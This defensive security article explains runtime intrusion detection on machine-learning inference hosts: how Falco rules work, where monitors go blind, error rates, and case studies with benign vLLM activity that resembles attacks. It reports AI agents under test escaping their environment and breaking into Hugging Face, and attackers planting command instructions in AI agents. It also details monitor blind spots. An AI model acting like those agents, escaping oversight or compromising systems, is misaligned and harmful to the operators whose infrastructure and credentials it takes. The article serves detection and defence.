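# Detecting intrusions on machine-learning inference hosts from process and file activity: rule design and false alarms

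## What is an inference host, and what can a monitor see on it?

Intrusion detection on an inference host means watching a machine that serves an AI model for signs that someone has broken into it. Software on the machine, called a runtime monitor, records which other programs each running program starts, which files it opens and where it connects. The monitor checks each record, or event, against written rules and raises an alert for someone to look into when one matches. Operators of databases and web servers use the same method. It is harder to use on inference hosts because a healthy one downloads large files, compiles code and starts child processes as part of its job, and an intruder's activity can look much the same.

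### From the machine down to the process

An inference server is software that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests. Examples are vLLM, SGLang, Triton Inference Server and Ollama. The inference host is the machine or container that runs this software.

The outermost layer is a computer with one or more GPUs, the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic. It usually runs Linux, whose core, the kernel, controls the hardware and what each program may use. The server often runs in a container, a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine, with its own files and list of running programs. A container starts from an image, a packaged set of files that includes the server and its libraries. All the containers on a machine normally share one kernel, so a single monitor at kernel level can watch them all.

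The server runs inside the container as a process, which is a running program with its own memory and an identifying number. It takes requests from the network and commonly starts worker processes to share the load, often one for each GPU. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), a study of malicious model files, describes how machine-learning frameworks spread work over child processes and over threads, which are separate lines of execution inside one process. PyTorch, for instance, can use extra processes just to load data.

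The model files sit on a disk that the container can read, and some formats can contain code that runs when the server opens them. The host also holds credentials, typically a token for downloading models from a hub such as Hugging Face, keys to cloud storage and, where Kubernetes manages the containers, a token for Kubernetes. Some of these are stored in files and others in environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts and keeps in memory.

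Every process except the first is the child of the process that started it, which is called its parent. The chain of parents is the process ancestry, and detection rules depend heavily on it. A shell is a program, such as bash, that takes commands and runs other programs. A shell started by a model server deserves a closer look than one started by an engineer's login session, which starts shells routinely.

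A process can calculate in its own memory without the kernel, but to open a file, start a program or reach the network, it has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. For example, `openat` opens a file, `execve` runs a program, and `connect` makes a network connection. File access takes several calls. The process opens a file by its path, receives a number that stands for the open file, and uses that number for each later read or write.

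### From a process start to an alert

Suppose someone opens an interactive bash session inside the server's container. An engineer might do so to debug a crash, and so might an intruder with stolen access to the cluster. On Linux a new program usually takes two system calls: `clone` or `fork` copies an existing process, and `execve` then replaces the copy's program with bash. (A worker process that is only a copy of the server produces the first call and not the second, so a rule about `execve` will not match it.)

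Falco, an open-source runtime monitor, catches the second call inside the kernel. It attaches to tracepoints, which are fixed places in the kernel's code where other software can hook in. It normally does this with an eBPF program, a small program that the kernel checks before running. Ali and Case explain that the checks limit stack size, instruction count and memory access. These limits protect the kernel but leave little room for complicated analysis within the program. On kernels too old for its eBPF program, Falco can use a kernel module instead.

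When `execve` finishes, the eBPF program writes an event. Falco's *Kernel Events* describes the layout as a header followed by the event's parameters. The header contains the time in nanoseconds, the thread ID, the event's length and type, and the number of parameters. Before version 0.42, Falco produced two events for each system call, one at the start and one at the end. It now passes on only the second. According to Falco's release notes, this change nearly halved the number of events and cut the monitor's processor use by up to 30%.

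The event then goes into a buffer, an area of memory that the kernel shares with ordinary programs. Douglas (2025), writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, describes two libraries as the foundation of Falco. The first, libscap, reads the event from the buffer. The second, libsinsp, adds details that the raw event lacks, such as the parent process's name, the earlier ancestors, and the container's name and image. It gets the process details from a table of running processes that Falco keeps up to date from earlier events, and the container details from the software that started the container.

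Falco then tests the event against its rules. If one matches, Falco fills in the rule's message and sends it to a log, a chat channel or a central store of security alerts. The bash session continues either way. The iximiuz Labs training course *Falco* stresses that the tool detects activity but does not block it.

### One rule, field by field

The rule below is a shortened form of "Terminal shell in container", one of the Falco's *Default Rules* entries that load without extra configuration.

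```yaml
- rule: Terminal shell in container
  desc: Someone opened an interactive shell in a container
  condition: >
    spawned_process and container
    and shell_procs and proc.tty != 0
  output: >
    Interactive shell | parent=%proc.pname
    command=%proc.cmdline image=%container.image.repository
  priority: NOTICE
  tags: [container, shell, mitre_execution]
```

The `rule` field is a unique name, and `desc` describes in a sentence what the rule detects. The `condition` field has four terms, and an event must satisfy all of them to trigger the rule. The first three are macros, which are named conditions that many rules share. `spawned_process` is true when the event is an `execve` or the similar `execveat`. `container` is true when the event did not come from the host itself, and `shell_procs` is true when the program's name is on a list of shells such as bash, sh and zsh. The last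 term, `proc.tty != 0`, requires a terminal, the text window through which a person types.

Each term removes a class of unwanted alerts. According to Falco's guide to rules, without the first term the monitor would report every system call that the shell then makes. The terminal term excludes shells that scripts start in the background, which iximiuz Labs calls the noisiest source of false alarms. As a result, the rule covers only interactive sessions. A different default rule, "Run shell untrusted", covers shells that server programs start, and it needs dozens of exceptions. The full version of the terminal rule has two more terms, one that checks that the shell is an entry point into the container and one that allows local exceptions to be added.

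The `output` field is the alert text, in which Falco replaces each name after a percent sign with a value from the event. `priority` is the severity and does not affect the order in which rules run. Falco's suggested levels are `NOTICE` for unexpected behaviour such as a surprising shell, `WARNING` for an unauthorised read and `ERROR` for writing to the file system. `tags` are labels for sorting; `mitre_execution` refers to a category in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. According to Falco's *Rule fields*, tags are optional and the other five fields are compulsory.

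### What leaves no event

A system-call monitor records requests to the kernel. Code running inside the server process, including an attacker's, produces no event if it makes no system calls. For example, it can read a credential already in the process's memory, or change a value there, without being recorded. The monitor also doesn't record the calculations on the GPU.

Even code that makes system calls may leave nothing recognisable. Ali and Case ran 84 files labelled as malicious models under ModelShield, their own system-call monitor. Twenty-three ran successfully without any malicious behaviour that the monitor could observe. Sixteen of those only printed text, and four wrote files to unimportant locations. Most look more like demonstrations than working attacks, so the figure does not measure how often real intruders go undetected. The monitor detects malicious code by its effects on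 the machine, so a payload without such effects looks like ordinary computing.

Events also do not show what a file's contents mean. An event can record that the server opened a file for reading, but not whether the file holds harmless numbers or a hidden program. By default, Falco traces the system calls that its active rules need, plus a set that keeps its own process table correct. Its documentation lists `write` among the calls it typically ignores, so a rule can alert when a process opens a start-up script for writing, but the alert does not show the line that the process then adds. An operator can switch on every supported call, but this reduces performance.

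The monitor can also miss events that it should have received. The buffers between the kernel and Falco have a fixed size, and Falco's main event stream runs on a single thread. If events arrive faster than Falco can read them, the buffer fills and the kernel drops new events. According to rough figures from users in Falco's troubleshooting guide, there is usually no trouble below about 1,000 events per second per processor core, but it may be harder to keep up above 3,000. The guide's sample log comes from a 96-processor machine that handled about 93,000 events per second, just under 1,000 per processor, with no drops. Another machine, with 128 processors, produced more than 164,000 events per second per processor, a load for which the guide has no solution yet. For the busiest servers in a fleet, the guide advises accepting a loss of 1 to 2% of events.

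If Falco loses the event that records the start of a process, its process table will lack an entry for that process, and rules that depend on the parent or the container may also fail for the process's later events. Falco's notes for version 0.44 describe how it restores missing entries by querying the kernel about running processes, which doesn't work for a process that has already exited.

Falco checks its drop counters every second and, depending on its settings, ignores a drop, logs it, raises an alert or shuts itself down. The alert is useful on an inference host. Ali and Case warn that running a model, or even a single loading command, can produce thousands of system calls in short bursts, enough to risk overflow. Loading is also when code hidden in a model file is likely to run. Falco's default selection of calls is smaller, and how often overflow occurs with it during loading has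 to be measured on the host in question.

### Whose system call was it?

Harmless and malicious activity can look the same at the level of system calls. Suppose the server process reads a file under `/etc`, where Linux keeps its configuration, and then connects to an outside address. The framework may have looked up a host name before downloading model weights, code inside the model file may have collected information and sent it away, or an intruder may have exploited a flaw in the server to run their own instructions.

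The kernel has a record of which thread made a system call and with what arguments, but not of which line of Python, or which part of a model file, led to it. Ali and Case give the example of `torch.load`, the PyTorch function that reads a saved model. One use of it can generate thousands of system calls from the framework's internals, third-party packages, the start-up of CUDA (Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs) and the dynamic linker, which finds shared libraries. Threads make these calls even harder to trace to their source, because a framework may give the same thread unrelated tasks one after another.

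If a shell's parent is the server process, something in the server started the shell, but process ancestry does not identify what. An earlier system by Casey and colleagues monitored models as they loaded and flagged calls such as `connect` and `execve`. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models it flagged were harmless, and they blame the missing context. Attributing a call to a model requires extra instrumentation inside the framework.

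### Counting the mistakes

A rule can match legitimate activity, which is a false alarm or false positive, or it can miss a real intrusion. The table shows both kinds of error for three tools that Ali and Case tested on 84 malicious and 252 benign model files. ModelScan and ModelAudit inspect a file without running it, while ModelShield runs the file and watches its system calls. Errors here are counted per file. For a rule on a live host they would be counted per event, but the same definitions apply.

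| Tool | Malicious, flagged | Malicious, missed | Benign, flagged | Benign, passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ModelShield | 47 | 37 | 0 | 252 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 9 | 16 | 236 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 2 | 91 | 161 |

Recall is the share of real intrusions, or malicious samples, that a rule detects. For ModelScan it is 75 out of 84, or 89%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign events that match the rule, here 16 out of 252, or 6.3%. Specificity is one minus that rate, or 93.7%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real. ModelScan flagged 91 files, of which 75 were malicious, so its precision is 82%.

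ModelAudit had the best recall of the three, 98%, but more than half its alerts were false (47% precision). ModelShield raised no false alarms and found 56% of the malicious files. Whether 56% is a poor result depends on what should count as an attack, because the 37 files it missed include the 23 that did nothing recognisably harmful, four that failed before they did anything and one that contained no malicious code. The other nine needed Windows or software packages that the test machine lacked.

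Precision also depends on the proportion of cases that are malicious, which was a quarter of the files in this test. On a working host nearly all activity is benign, so the same false-positive rate would give much lower precision.

A rule's statistical specificity is the share of benign activity it leaves alone. In everyday speech, a "specific" rule is a narrow one, which matches few kinds of activity, but a broad rule can also have high statistical specificity. For example, an alert on any new program in a container is broad, but if the server never starts another program once it is running, the rule raises no false alarms in that period. An alert on any read of `/proc/cpuinfo`, a file that describes the processor, is very narrow. But intruders read that file to learn about a machine, and frameworks read it to detect the hardware, so the rule could match every healthy start. Its specificity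 would then be zero if counted by server start, but close to 100% if counted by event, because opening the file is only one of the thousands of calls that a start can produce. A specificity figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it states what was counted.

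## What have intruders done on machines that serve AI models?

Most of the intrusions that companies have described in detail began in a program near an inference server rather than in the server itself. The program was a worker that prepares datasets, a gateway that forwards requests to model providers, or a workflow engine. These programs hold much the same credentials as an inference server and also accept untrusted input, so the cases are still a fair guide to what a rule has to catch. The one attack described here that hit an inference server, LMDeploy in April 2026, started no process and wrote no file.

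### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a public site for sharing models and datasets. Worker machines in its production cluster open the datasets that users upload so that others can preview and search the rows. The intruder first gained access to one of these workers. It processed data rather than serving models, but like an inference server, it read complicated files from outside while holding cloud and cluster credentials.

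The intruder was a group of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses each action. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the intrusion came from GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that they were trying to get the benchmark's solutions. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later put the number of agents at roughly 700, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

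The agents first escaped from OpenAI's test environment and took over a code sandbox that a customer of another cloud company had left open, which they used as their base. OpenAI's August technical report gives the fullest account of what followed. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a format in which one file can refer to data stored in another. The references pointed to files on the disk of the worker that processed the dataset. The worker opened these files and returned their contents through the normal preview function. One of them, `/proc/self/environ`, which holds a process's environment variables on Linux, contained production credentials.

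At this point no command had run, the worker had started no child process, and the stolen data had left through the site's public interface like any other preview. A monitor could have recorded only that the worker, whose job is to open files, had opened an unusual one. Elastic, which sells detection software, notes that the agents had earlier tried to make the worker fetch cloud credentials from a network address, but that a list of permitted addresses stopped them. A blocked request makes no connection, so at most it would appear in the application's own log.

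Another uploaded file made a worker return a small piece of its own memory. Here there was not even a suspicious path to record.

Later on 11 July the agents moved from reading files to running code. The worker passed part of a dataset's configuration through a template engine, software that fills in the blanks in a text, and the engine executed text that the agents had supplied. The worker then ran an operating-system command, the first action in the intrusion that a rule about child processes could have matched. By the end of the intrusion, agents had run code on 41 workers.

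The intruders kept control of the workers with a small Python script. Every five seconds it fetched a file of instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset, ran any new shell commands and uploaded the results to the same dataset. This traffic would have looked normal on a Hugging Face worker, or on any inference host that downloads its models from the site, so a rule that trusts known domains would not have flagged it. Repeated contact at short intervals from a process that has just started shells is a better sign of intrusion.

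The script also collected temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service, an internal network address where a cloud machine can get credentials and information about itself. An agent used the worker's Kubernetes access to enter a privileged container, and from there gained root access, which gives full control, on the underlying machine. Another stolen secret belonged to a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a configuration error had given that tool's account full administrator rights. Under 13 hours passed between the first code running in a single worker and administrative access across several clusters, according to OpenAI's report. The agents then took keys for the company's private network, code repositories and messaging system.

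The published accounts describe little of the activity that rules on persistence locations are written to detect. The agents created new containers with the host's file system attached, and noze describes a set of self-restarting processes on eleven machines. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's account, which says that on the last day the agents set up a loader that fetched its code from a public text-sharing site each time they submitted work to a new sandbox. Such a loader returns after a restart without a start-up file on the machine.

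### What the 17,600 actions count

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company's replay page lists 17,613 actions. About 4,900 took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had read or run anything on a worker, and 7,677 took place on 11 July. Hugging Face said in its report that most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

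According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered the agents' own logs from the outside sandbox and matched them with records from its platform. The total therefore counts what the attacker tried, not how many events a runtime monitor on the workers recorded or how many chances a rule had to match.

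Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses a language model to sort alerts, which connected several signals into one case. However, according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several layers of monitoring, including runtime analysis, had produced signals during the intrusion. Their severity stayed too low, and they were not connected in time. The agents did much of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

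In a similar case at OpenAI, a monitoring tool reported on 27 June that something in the company's research network was scanning ports (trying many network services in turn). Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. The alert was correct, and the scan did come from a test. Responders often close an alert when they know its cause, and in this case the known cause hid the early part of the problem.

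Elastic has matched each stage of the intrusion to rules it already ships, including rules for unexpected child processes of a web server, reads of Kubernetes tokens and searches through environment variables. It worked from public reports and replayed the intrusion with mock data. The exercise shows that the agents used familiar methods, but not that the rules would have fired on Hugging Face's workers, or how often they would have fired on a day without an intrusion. Elastic also notes that a host monitor can detect the theft of a credential but not its later use from elsewhere, for which a defender needs the audit logs of Kubernetes and the cloud provider.

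### LMDeploy, April 2026

LMDeploy is an inference server for language models, including models that accept images. A request can give the web address of an image, and vulnerable versions fetched any address they received without checking where it led. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, let an outsider make the server connect to addresses on its internal network.

Sysdig, a security company, put a vulnerable copy online as a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers. *CVE-2026-33626* (Sysdig, 2026) reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub listed the flaw on its main advisory page, although nobody had published a working exploit. Sysdig set up the decoy only after that listing, by which time the advisory had already been in the project's own repository for three days, so the decoy would have missed any earlier attacks. The figure is best treated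 as an upper limit on the time defenders had.

The attacker sent ten requests in about eight and a half minutes, first instructing the server to fetch credentials from Amazon's metadata service. Later requests tried the usual Redis and MySQL database ports on the server itself, and an outside domain that records who contacts it. The attacker also read the server's list of functions and tried one that disconnects the parts of a distributed LMDeploy installation from each other.

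All of this happened inside the server process, through the same code that fetches ordinary images. The attacker started no shell and left no file. A monitor could have recorded only the `connect` calls, which differed from normal ones in their destination.

Sysdig lists Falco rules that alert when a container contacts a metadata service. These would match the first request on a real machine, but Sysdig does not report that they fired on the decoy. It also advises watching more broadly for connections from inference processes to internal addresses, which it says "should be zero in normal operation". That is hard to reconcile with the same article's statements that such deployments typically come with an internal Redis cache and a database, and that LMDeploy's distributed mode links several engines over the network. On a server of that kind, the broader rule would need a list of permitted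 internal destinations to be usable.

### LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra

In August 2026 Microsoft published three investigations of break-ins at real organisations, involving the products LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra. LiteLLM is a gateway between applications and model providers, and it holds the keys for each provider. RAGFlow finds passages in documents for a model to use in its answers. Kestra runs automated workflows. None of the three runs a model itself. Microsoft assesses with high confidence that the attackers got in through interfaces open to the internet. It used its endpoint monitoring records, but does not say which alert first drew attention to each case.

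The LiteLLM intrusion is the closest to what rule writers usually expect. The gateway process started a shell and Python, which Microsoft calls the earliest valuable lead in the case. The Python code read `/proc/1/environ`, which holds the environment variables of the container's first process. In many containers, that process is the gateway itself. The code extracted anything that looked like a key, password or database address and sent the results away. Hugging Face's worker had exposed the same kind of information through `/proc/self/environ`, so a rule that names only one path would miss the other case.

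The attackers then downloaded a program into a temporary directory and gave it the name and arguments of a routine system service. They used the stolen database address to copy LiteLLM's tables of provider settings and the access keys it had issued to its users. They also installed software that mines cryptocurrency, after removing rival miners' scheduled jobs. To keep their access, they added an SSH key, which allows remote login, to a service account and created scheduled jobs of their own.

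The RAGFlow intrusion began much more quietly. The server process used its own web client to fetch an address supplied by the attackers, which belonged to a service that records such visits, and no child process appeared. Several days later, the attackers were running code in the same service. This delay is the most useful finding of the case for defenders, because an alert on the first connection could have given them days to act. Microsoft could not establish which flaw the attackers used, because the vulnerable parts of RAGFlow all run inside one process and look alike to an endpoint monitor.

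The later stage did leave traces on the host. Python code, run in sequence, found where RAGFlow was installed, wrote a hidden file among the application's files and changed a start-up module so that RAGFlow would load the hidden file every time it started. The application then captured each model provider's key as a user typed it into the settings page, and sent it out. Because the keys were already passing through the process's memory, the attackers did not have to open a credential file. The action to detect was the write to the start-up module, which is not one of the usual places for persistence, such as the system's scheduler or a login script. Restarting the container from its original image would discard such a change.

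In the Kestra case, the attackers most likely bypassed the login and defined a workflow that made Kestra's worker start shells. Workflow engines are meant to run commands, so a shell under Kestra's worker is weaker evidence of an intrusion than a shell under LiteLLM. The commands that followed were stronger evidence. They used the Docker socket, a special file through which a program can control the software that runs containers, to read the environment variables of other containers on the machine. They also downloaded a miner, renamed it and connected it to a mining pool. A later script collected more data and saved it in Kestra's own key-value store, where the attackers could fetch it through the application without a new outgoing connection.

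### Ninety days of honeypots

Microsoft's cases come from real victims, so they include only intrusions that someone noticed. Decoys partly avoid that selection because every visitor to a decoy is suspect. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes what the security company Wiz saw on decoys running LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, ChromaDB, Ollama and other AI software. Ollama is the only inference server it names, and it describes no attack particular to Ollama. Wiz does not give the number of decoys, attackers or attempts, so the study is evidence of what attackers do but not of how often they do it. It also cannot measure false alarms, because decoys have no real users.

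Attackers exploited a LiteLLM function that tests the configuration of an outside tool by starting the program named in it. The gateway started Python, which downloaded a miner into a hidden temporary directory, launched it as a separate process and deleted the directory, while the miner kept running. A later search of the disk would have found almost nothing, but a runtime monitor could have recorded the gateway starting Python, the new file, the start of the miner and the deletion. Microsoft suspects that the same flaw is one of those involved in its own LiteLLM case.

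Other attackers targeted AI agents with a tool for running commands. They appear to have sent the agents text instructing them to run a command that looked up a domain the attackers controlled, so that the lookup would confirm that the instruction had worked. Wiz did not capture the text and inferred it from the processes it saw. In successful sessions, the attackers then installed a miner. The agent software had started the shell through a feature its operators had switched on, so process ancestry alone would not distinguish it from a shell that a legitimate user had requested.

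Wiz also describes attackers who looked for LiteLLM's master key, which gives full control of the gateway. Wiz says they took it from the memory of the running process, but the code printed in the article starts a new Python interpreter, which loads its own copy of LiteLLM and cannot read the gateway's memory. If the attackers ran the code as printed, they started a process that a rule could match. In the same sessions they searched LiteLLM's configuration files, which is also visible.

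Some attackers could use the gateway without breaking in, because they had reached decoys that still had LiteLLM's default master key. They sent a normal chat request asking which model was answering, to find out what they could steal or use for free. On the host, this looks like normal gateway activity, and only the gateway's request log could show that the caller was an outsider.

### The signs each case left

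A monitor that watched only process starts and file activity would have recorded nothing suspicious in four of the rows below: the return of worker memory at Hugging Face, the LMDeploy session, the first contact with RAGFlow and the use of LiteLLM's default key. A monitor that also watched connections could have found an unusual one in two of those four. "None reported" means that the investigators describe no such action, though one may still have taken place.

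| Case | Child process | Persistence write | Credential access | Unusual connection | Process or file trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: worker returns local files | None | None reported | Yes, its own environment variables | None reported | File read only |
| Hugging Face: worker returns memory | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | **None** |
| Hugging Face: injected code | Yes | New containers; no start-up file reported | Yes, cluster and cloud credentials | Yes, but to a familiar site | Yes |
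| LMDeploy decoy | None | None | Attempted, over the network | Yes, metadata service and internal ports | **None** |
| LiteLLM (Microsoft) | Yes | Yes, SSH key and scheduled jobs | Yes, environment variables and database | Yes | Yes |
| RAGFlow: first contact | None | None reported | None reported | Yes | **None** |
| RAGFlow: later stage | Yes | Yes, application start-up module and SSH key | Yes, inside the application | Yes | Yes |
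| Kestra | Yes, but normal for this software | None reported | Yes, other containers' variables | Yes, mining pool | Yes |
| LiteLLM decoy: miner | Yes | None reported | None reported | Yes, download | Yes, briefly on disk |
| Agent decoys: injected instructions | Yes, through the agent's own tool | None reported | None reported | Yes, domain lookup | Yes |
| LiteLLM decoy: default key | None reported | None reported | None on the host | None reported | **None** |

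## What does a healthy inference server do that looks like an attack?

The intruders in those cases left four kinds of trace: child processes, writes that survive a restart, credential reads and unusual connections. A healthy vLLM server can produce similar traces of all four kinds before it answers its first request. Most of this activity adapts a general-purpose program to one model and one GPU, and much of it stops once the server is running.

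### Starting up and importing packages

vLLM's main process handles web requests and starts a separate engine process to run the model. In *Build VLLM without installing gcc?*, a June 2025 thread on vLLM's forum, a user posted the log of a failed start. The main process detected an Nvidia GPU at 01:58:58. Sixteen seconds later the detection message appears again, just before the engine's first line. The repeat suggests that the engine was a fresh Python interpreter and not a copy of the main process. If so, a monitor would have recorded the server running Python through `execve`, much as the gateway did in Microsoft's LiteLLM case.

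A healthy inference server can start a C compiler within seconds of launching, even for code that its model never uses. In one case, a user tried to serve Llama 3.1 8B with vLLM, and the engine failed because the container had no C compiler. The engine had also imported vLLM's code for Mamba, a different type of model. That code uses Triton, a compiler for GPU programs (not the Triton Inference Server). During the import, Triton tried to build a small C library that it uses to call Nvidia's driver.

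Triton writes the C source to a temporary directory and compiles it into a shared library, which is code that a running program can load. It copies the library into a cache and loads it. It may also run `ldconfig`, a system utility that lists installed libraries, to find Nvidia's. An intruder who compiles a tool on a victim's machine takes much the same steps.

Imports can also cause network activity. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) examined why an earlier tool had flagged a harmless model for opening a socket, one end of a network connection. The call came from a package that the Hugging Face Hub client depends on, not from the model. The paper's own system finishes imports and GPU checks before it starts tracing, and the remaining loading activity was narrow and predictable. This required about 20 extra set-up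 steps, because some libraries postpone part of their set-up until first use. A live host isn't prepared this way, so its monitor can see import activity in the middle of loading.

vLLM's *Security* page describes two other start-up habits that would look bad elsewhere. Unless the operator restricts the list, every worker process loads every general plugin it finds among the installed packages. An intruder who installed a package could use this to run code at each start, as the RAGFlow attackers did by changing a start-up module. vLLM also uses PyTorch's distributed component even on a single machine, and by default this can open a port on all network interfaces, as a simple backdoor would.

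According to vLLM's container instructions, the server can run as an ordinary user, but that user must be able to write to `/home/vllm` and `/opt/uv/cache`. An intruder would also write to a home directory to add an SSH key or a login script.

### Downloading the model

If the model is not on disk, vLLM usually downloads it with the Hugging Face Hub client. The client looks for an access token in the `HF_TOKEN` environment variable or in a file under the user's cache directory. It then connects to the site and writes files that can total hundreds of gigabytes. A monitor would record the same three steps, reading a secret, contacting an outside address and saving a large file, if an intruder stole a token and downloaded a tool.

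Some operators have a separate container fetch the model. *AI Inference Server Observability in Kubernetes* (Hirschberg, 2026) describes how KServe, a system for running model servers on Kubernetes, does this. (Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells runtime monitoring.) A start-up container called the storage initializer fetches the model from cloud storage, the Hub or an attached disk and writes it to `/mnt/models`, and the server reads it from there. A plain vLLM deployment downloads the model itself, into the Hub client's cache or a directory the operator chooses.

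When a storage initializer downloads the model, the outside connection and the large write come from a container that exits before the server starts. If the server process later contacts the Hub, the connection is more surprising than on a host where the server downloads its own model. It doesn't prove an intrusion, because vLLM may download GPU code at start-up even when the model is already on disk.

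### Model files that can run code

Many PyTorch models use pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and an instruction can call a Python function with arguments that the file supplies, so loading the file can run a shell command. Digregorio and colleagues point out that this is part of how pickle works, not a flaw in one program. A safetensors file has a short header that gives the name, type and position of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers, and contains no instructions to run.

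The same event therefore means different things for the two formats. Ali and Case give the example of heavy file activity during loading, which is harmless for safetensors but may be a running payload for pickle. The difference is even clearer when the server starts a child process, such as a shell, while reading the file. A pickle file is itself a suspect, but with a safetensors file the cause has to be something else, such as a compiler running at the same time or an exploited flaw.

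A monitor that records only file paths can't always tell what format a model file is in. A name ending in `.bin` may belong to a pickle inside a ZIP archive, a bare pickle, or a PyTorch TorchScript archive. Ali and Case's ModelShield reads the beginning of the file to identify the format.

PyTorch has reduced the risk. According to Hirschberg, `torch.load` now accepts only arrays of numbers, simple values and types that the user has allowed. Digregorio and colleagues tested this `weights_only` setting on 334 models. It blocked all the malicious ones, but by the dataset's original labels it also blocked 96 of 254 benign ones. They consider this expected because the setting is meant for files of weights, not files that also contain a model's structure or use outside libraries. Operators who need to load such a file have a reason to turn the setting off, which lets the pickle call any function.

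Some models also come with separate Python files, because the server has no built-in code for their design. vLLM runs these files only if the operator turns on `trust_remote_code`, which was off in the June log. With the option on, the server saves the files in a cache and imports them, much as an intruder might save and run a script. The weights beside them may well be in safetensors, so that format doesn't show that the model came without code. The program that reads a supposedly safe format can also have a flaw. CVE-2025-1550, disclosed in early 2025, let a `.keras` file run code as it loaded, even in Keras's safe mode.

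### Compiling code for the GPU

The programs that run on a GPU are called kernels, but are unrelated to the Linux kernel. The fastest kernel for an operation depends on the model and the GPU, so vLLM and the libraries it uses compile many of their kernels when they are needed, which is called just-in-time compilation. A reply in the forum thread *Why using devel image to build final vLLM docker image?* explains that shipping a version for every case would make the package gigantic. The official container image therefore includes gcc and Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, and an intruder who gets into the container will find both.

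PyTorch's `torch.compile` records the model's operations as a graph. vLLM may split this graph before a component called TorchInductor compiles each part. According to PyTorch's documentation, TorchInductor can generate several kernels for one operation and time them to pick the fastest. It writes many of these kernels in Triton's language, and Triton compiles them.

FlashInfer, a library of prewritten kernels, produces the process tree that looks most like an attack. An error report from August 2025 in *FlashInfer latest version is not working with vLLM* shows FlashInfer starting the build tool ninja from inside vLLM's engine process. A user's log from July 2026 in *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?* shows the engine running nvcc during start-up, with its output directed to `~/.cache/flashinfer`. Ninja runs each build command through `/bin/sh`, so the inference server on a healthy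 host can start ninja, which starts a shell, which starts a compiler.

That user had installed vLLM's standard package, which already contains compiled code, and wanted to keep compilers off the production machine. The server first failed because it could not find nvcc, and then because a CUDA header file was missing. vLLM's GPU installation page now gives a command that fetches precompiled FlashInfer kernels in advance. Without them, vLLM downloads and compiles kernels at start-up, which can add several minutes on Nvidia's Hopper and later GPUs.

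The server stores the compilation results in several caches. vLLM uses `~/.cache/vllm/torch_compile_cache` and normally has Triton write there too. If the operator disables vLLM's compile cache, Triton uses `~/.triton/cache` instead. PyTorch's default is `/tmp/torchinductor_<username>`. The server then runs compiled code from these writable directories. The attackers on Wiz's LiteLLM decoy also ran a program they had put in a hidden temporary directory.

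The caches are themselves worth attacking. According to vLLM's *Security* page, the server loads cached files without checking their integrity, and some are in formats that can run code, so anyone who can write to the cache may be able to take over the server. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) reports that Triton loads a cached kernel after a simple match on its signature and arguments, but it calls the potential for outright exploitation unclear and puts more weight on crashes and corrupted results. The server routinely writes to the cache during start-up, but a write by another process deserves attention.

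### First starts and later ones

When vLLM first starts, its caches are empty, so it compiles the model and saves the results. vLLM's introduction to `torch.compile` calls this a cold start. On a warm start, vLLM loads the saved files and compiles little or nothing. In benchmarks for Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025), filling the Triton cache in advance cut start-up time by about 30%.

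A server that has started for months without running compilers can run them again after an upgrade, a change of GPU or a changed setting. Triton stores each kernel under a key that depends on Triton itself, the source code, the type of GPU, the compiler options and certain environment variables. In the July log, FlashInfer's cache path contains its version number, 0.6.12, and the number 89, which identifies the GPU generation. If the cache is stored only inside the container, every replacement container starts with an empty cache and has to compile again.

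A team can learn only so much from watching a single start. A record from a warm host would contain no compilers, so the next upgrade would look like an intrusion, while a record from a cold host would make compilers seem normal at every start.

### Warm-up, serving and restarts

vLLM runs the model at many batch sizes (67 in the June log) before it takes requests, and records the GPU operations so that it can replay them with less delay. Someone monitoring GPU use might mistake this for a cryptocurrency miner because the GPU is busy while the server has no users.

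vLLM's design notes guarantee that `torch.compile` finishes before the first request and that no request triggers more compilation by it. A compiler that starts an hour into serving is therefore much stronger evidence of an intrusion than one that starts in the server's first minute. The guarantee covers only `torch.compile`. Triton compiles a kernel whenever it lacks a cached copy, so operators need to check whether their server does this while handling requests.

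Some activity during serving still looks like an attack. If a model accepts images, users can send the server a web address to fetch, a function the LMDeploy attacker abused. vLLM lets the operator restrict which domains are permitted. It also has an optional demonstration tool that uses a Docker container to run Python code written by the model. When the tool is on, a chat request can legitimately start new containers and run unfamiliar programs inside them.

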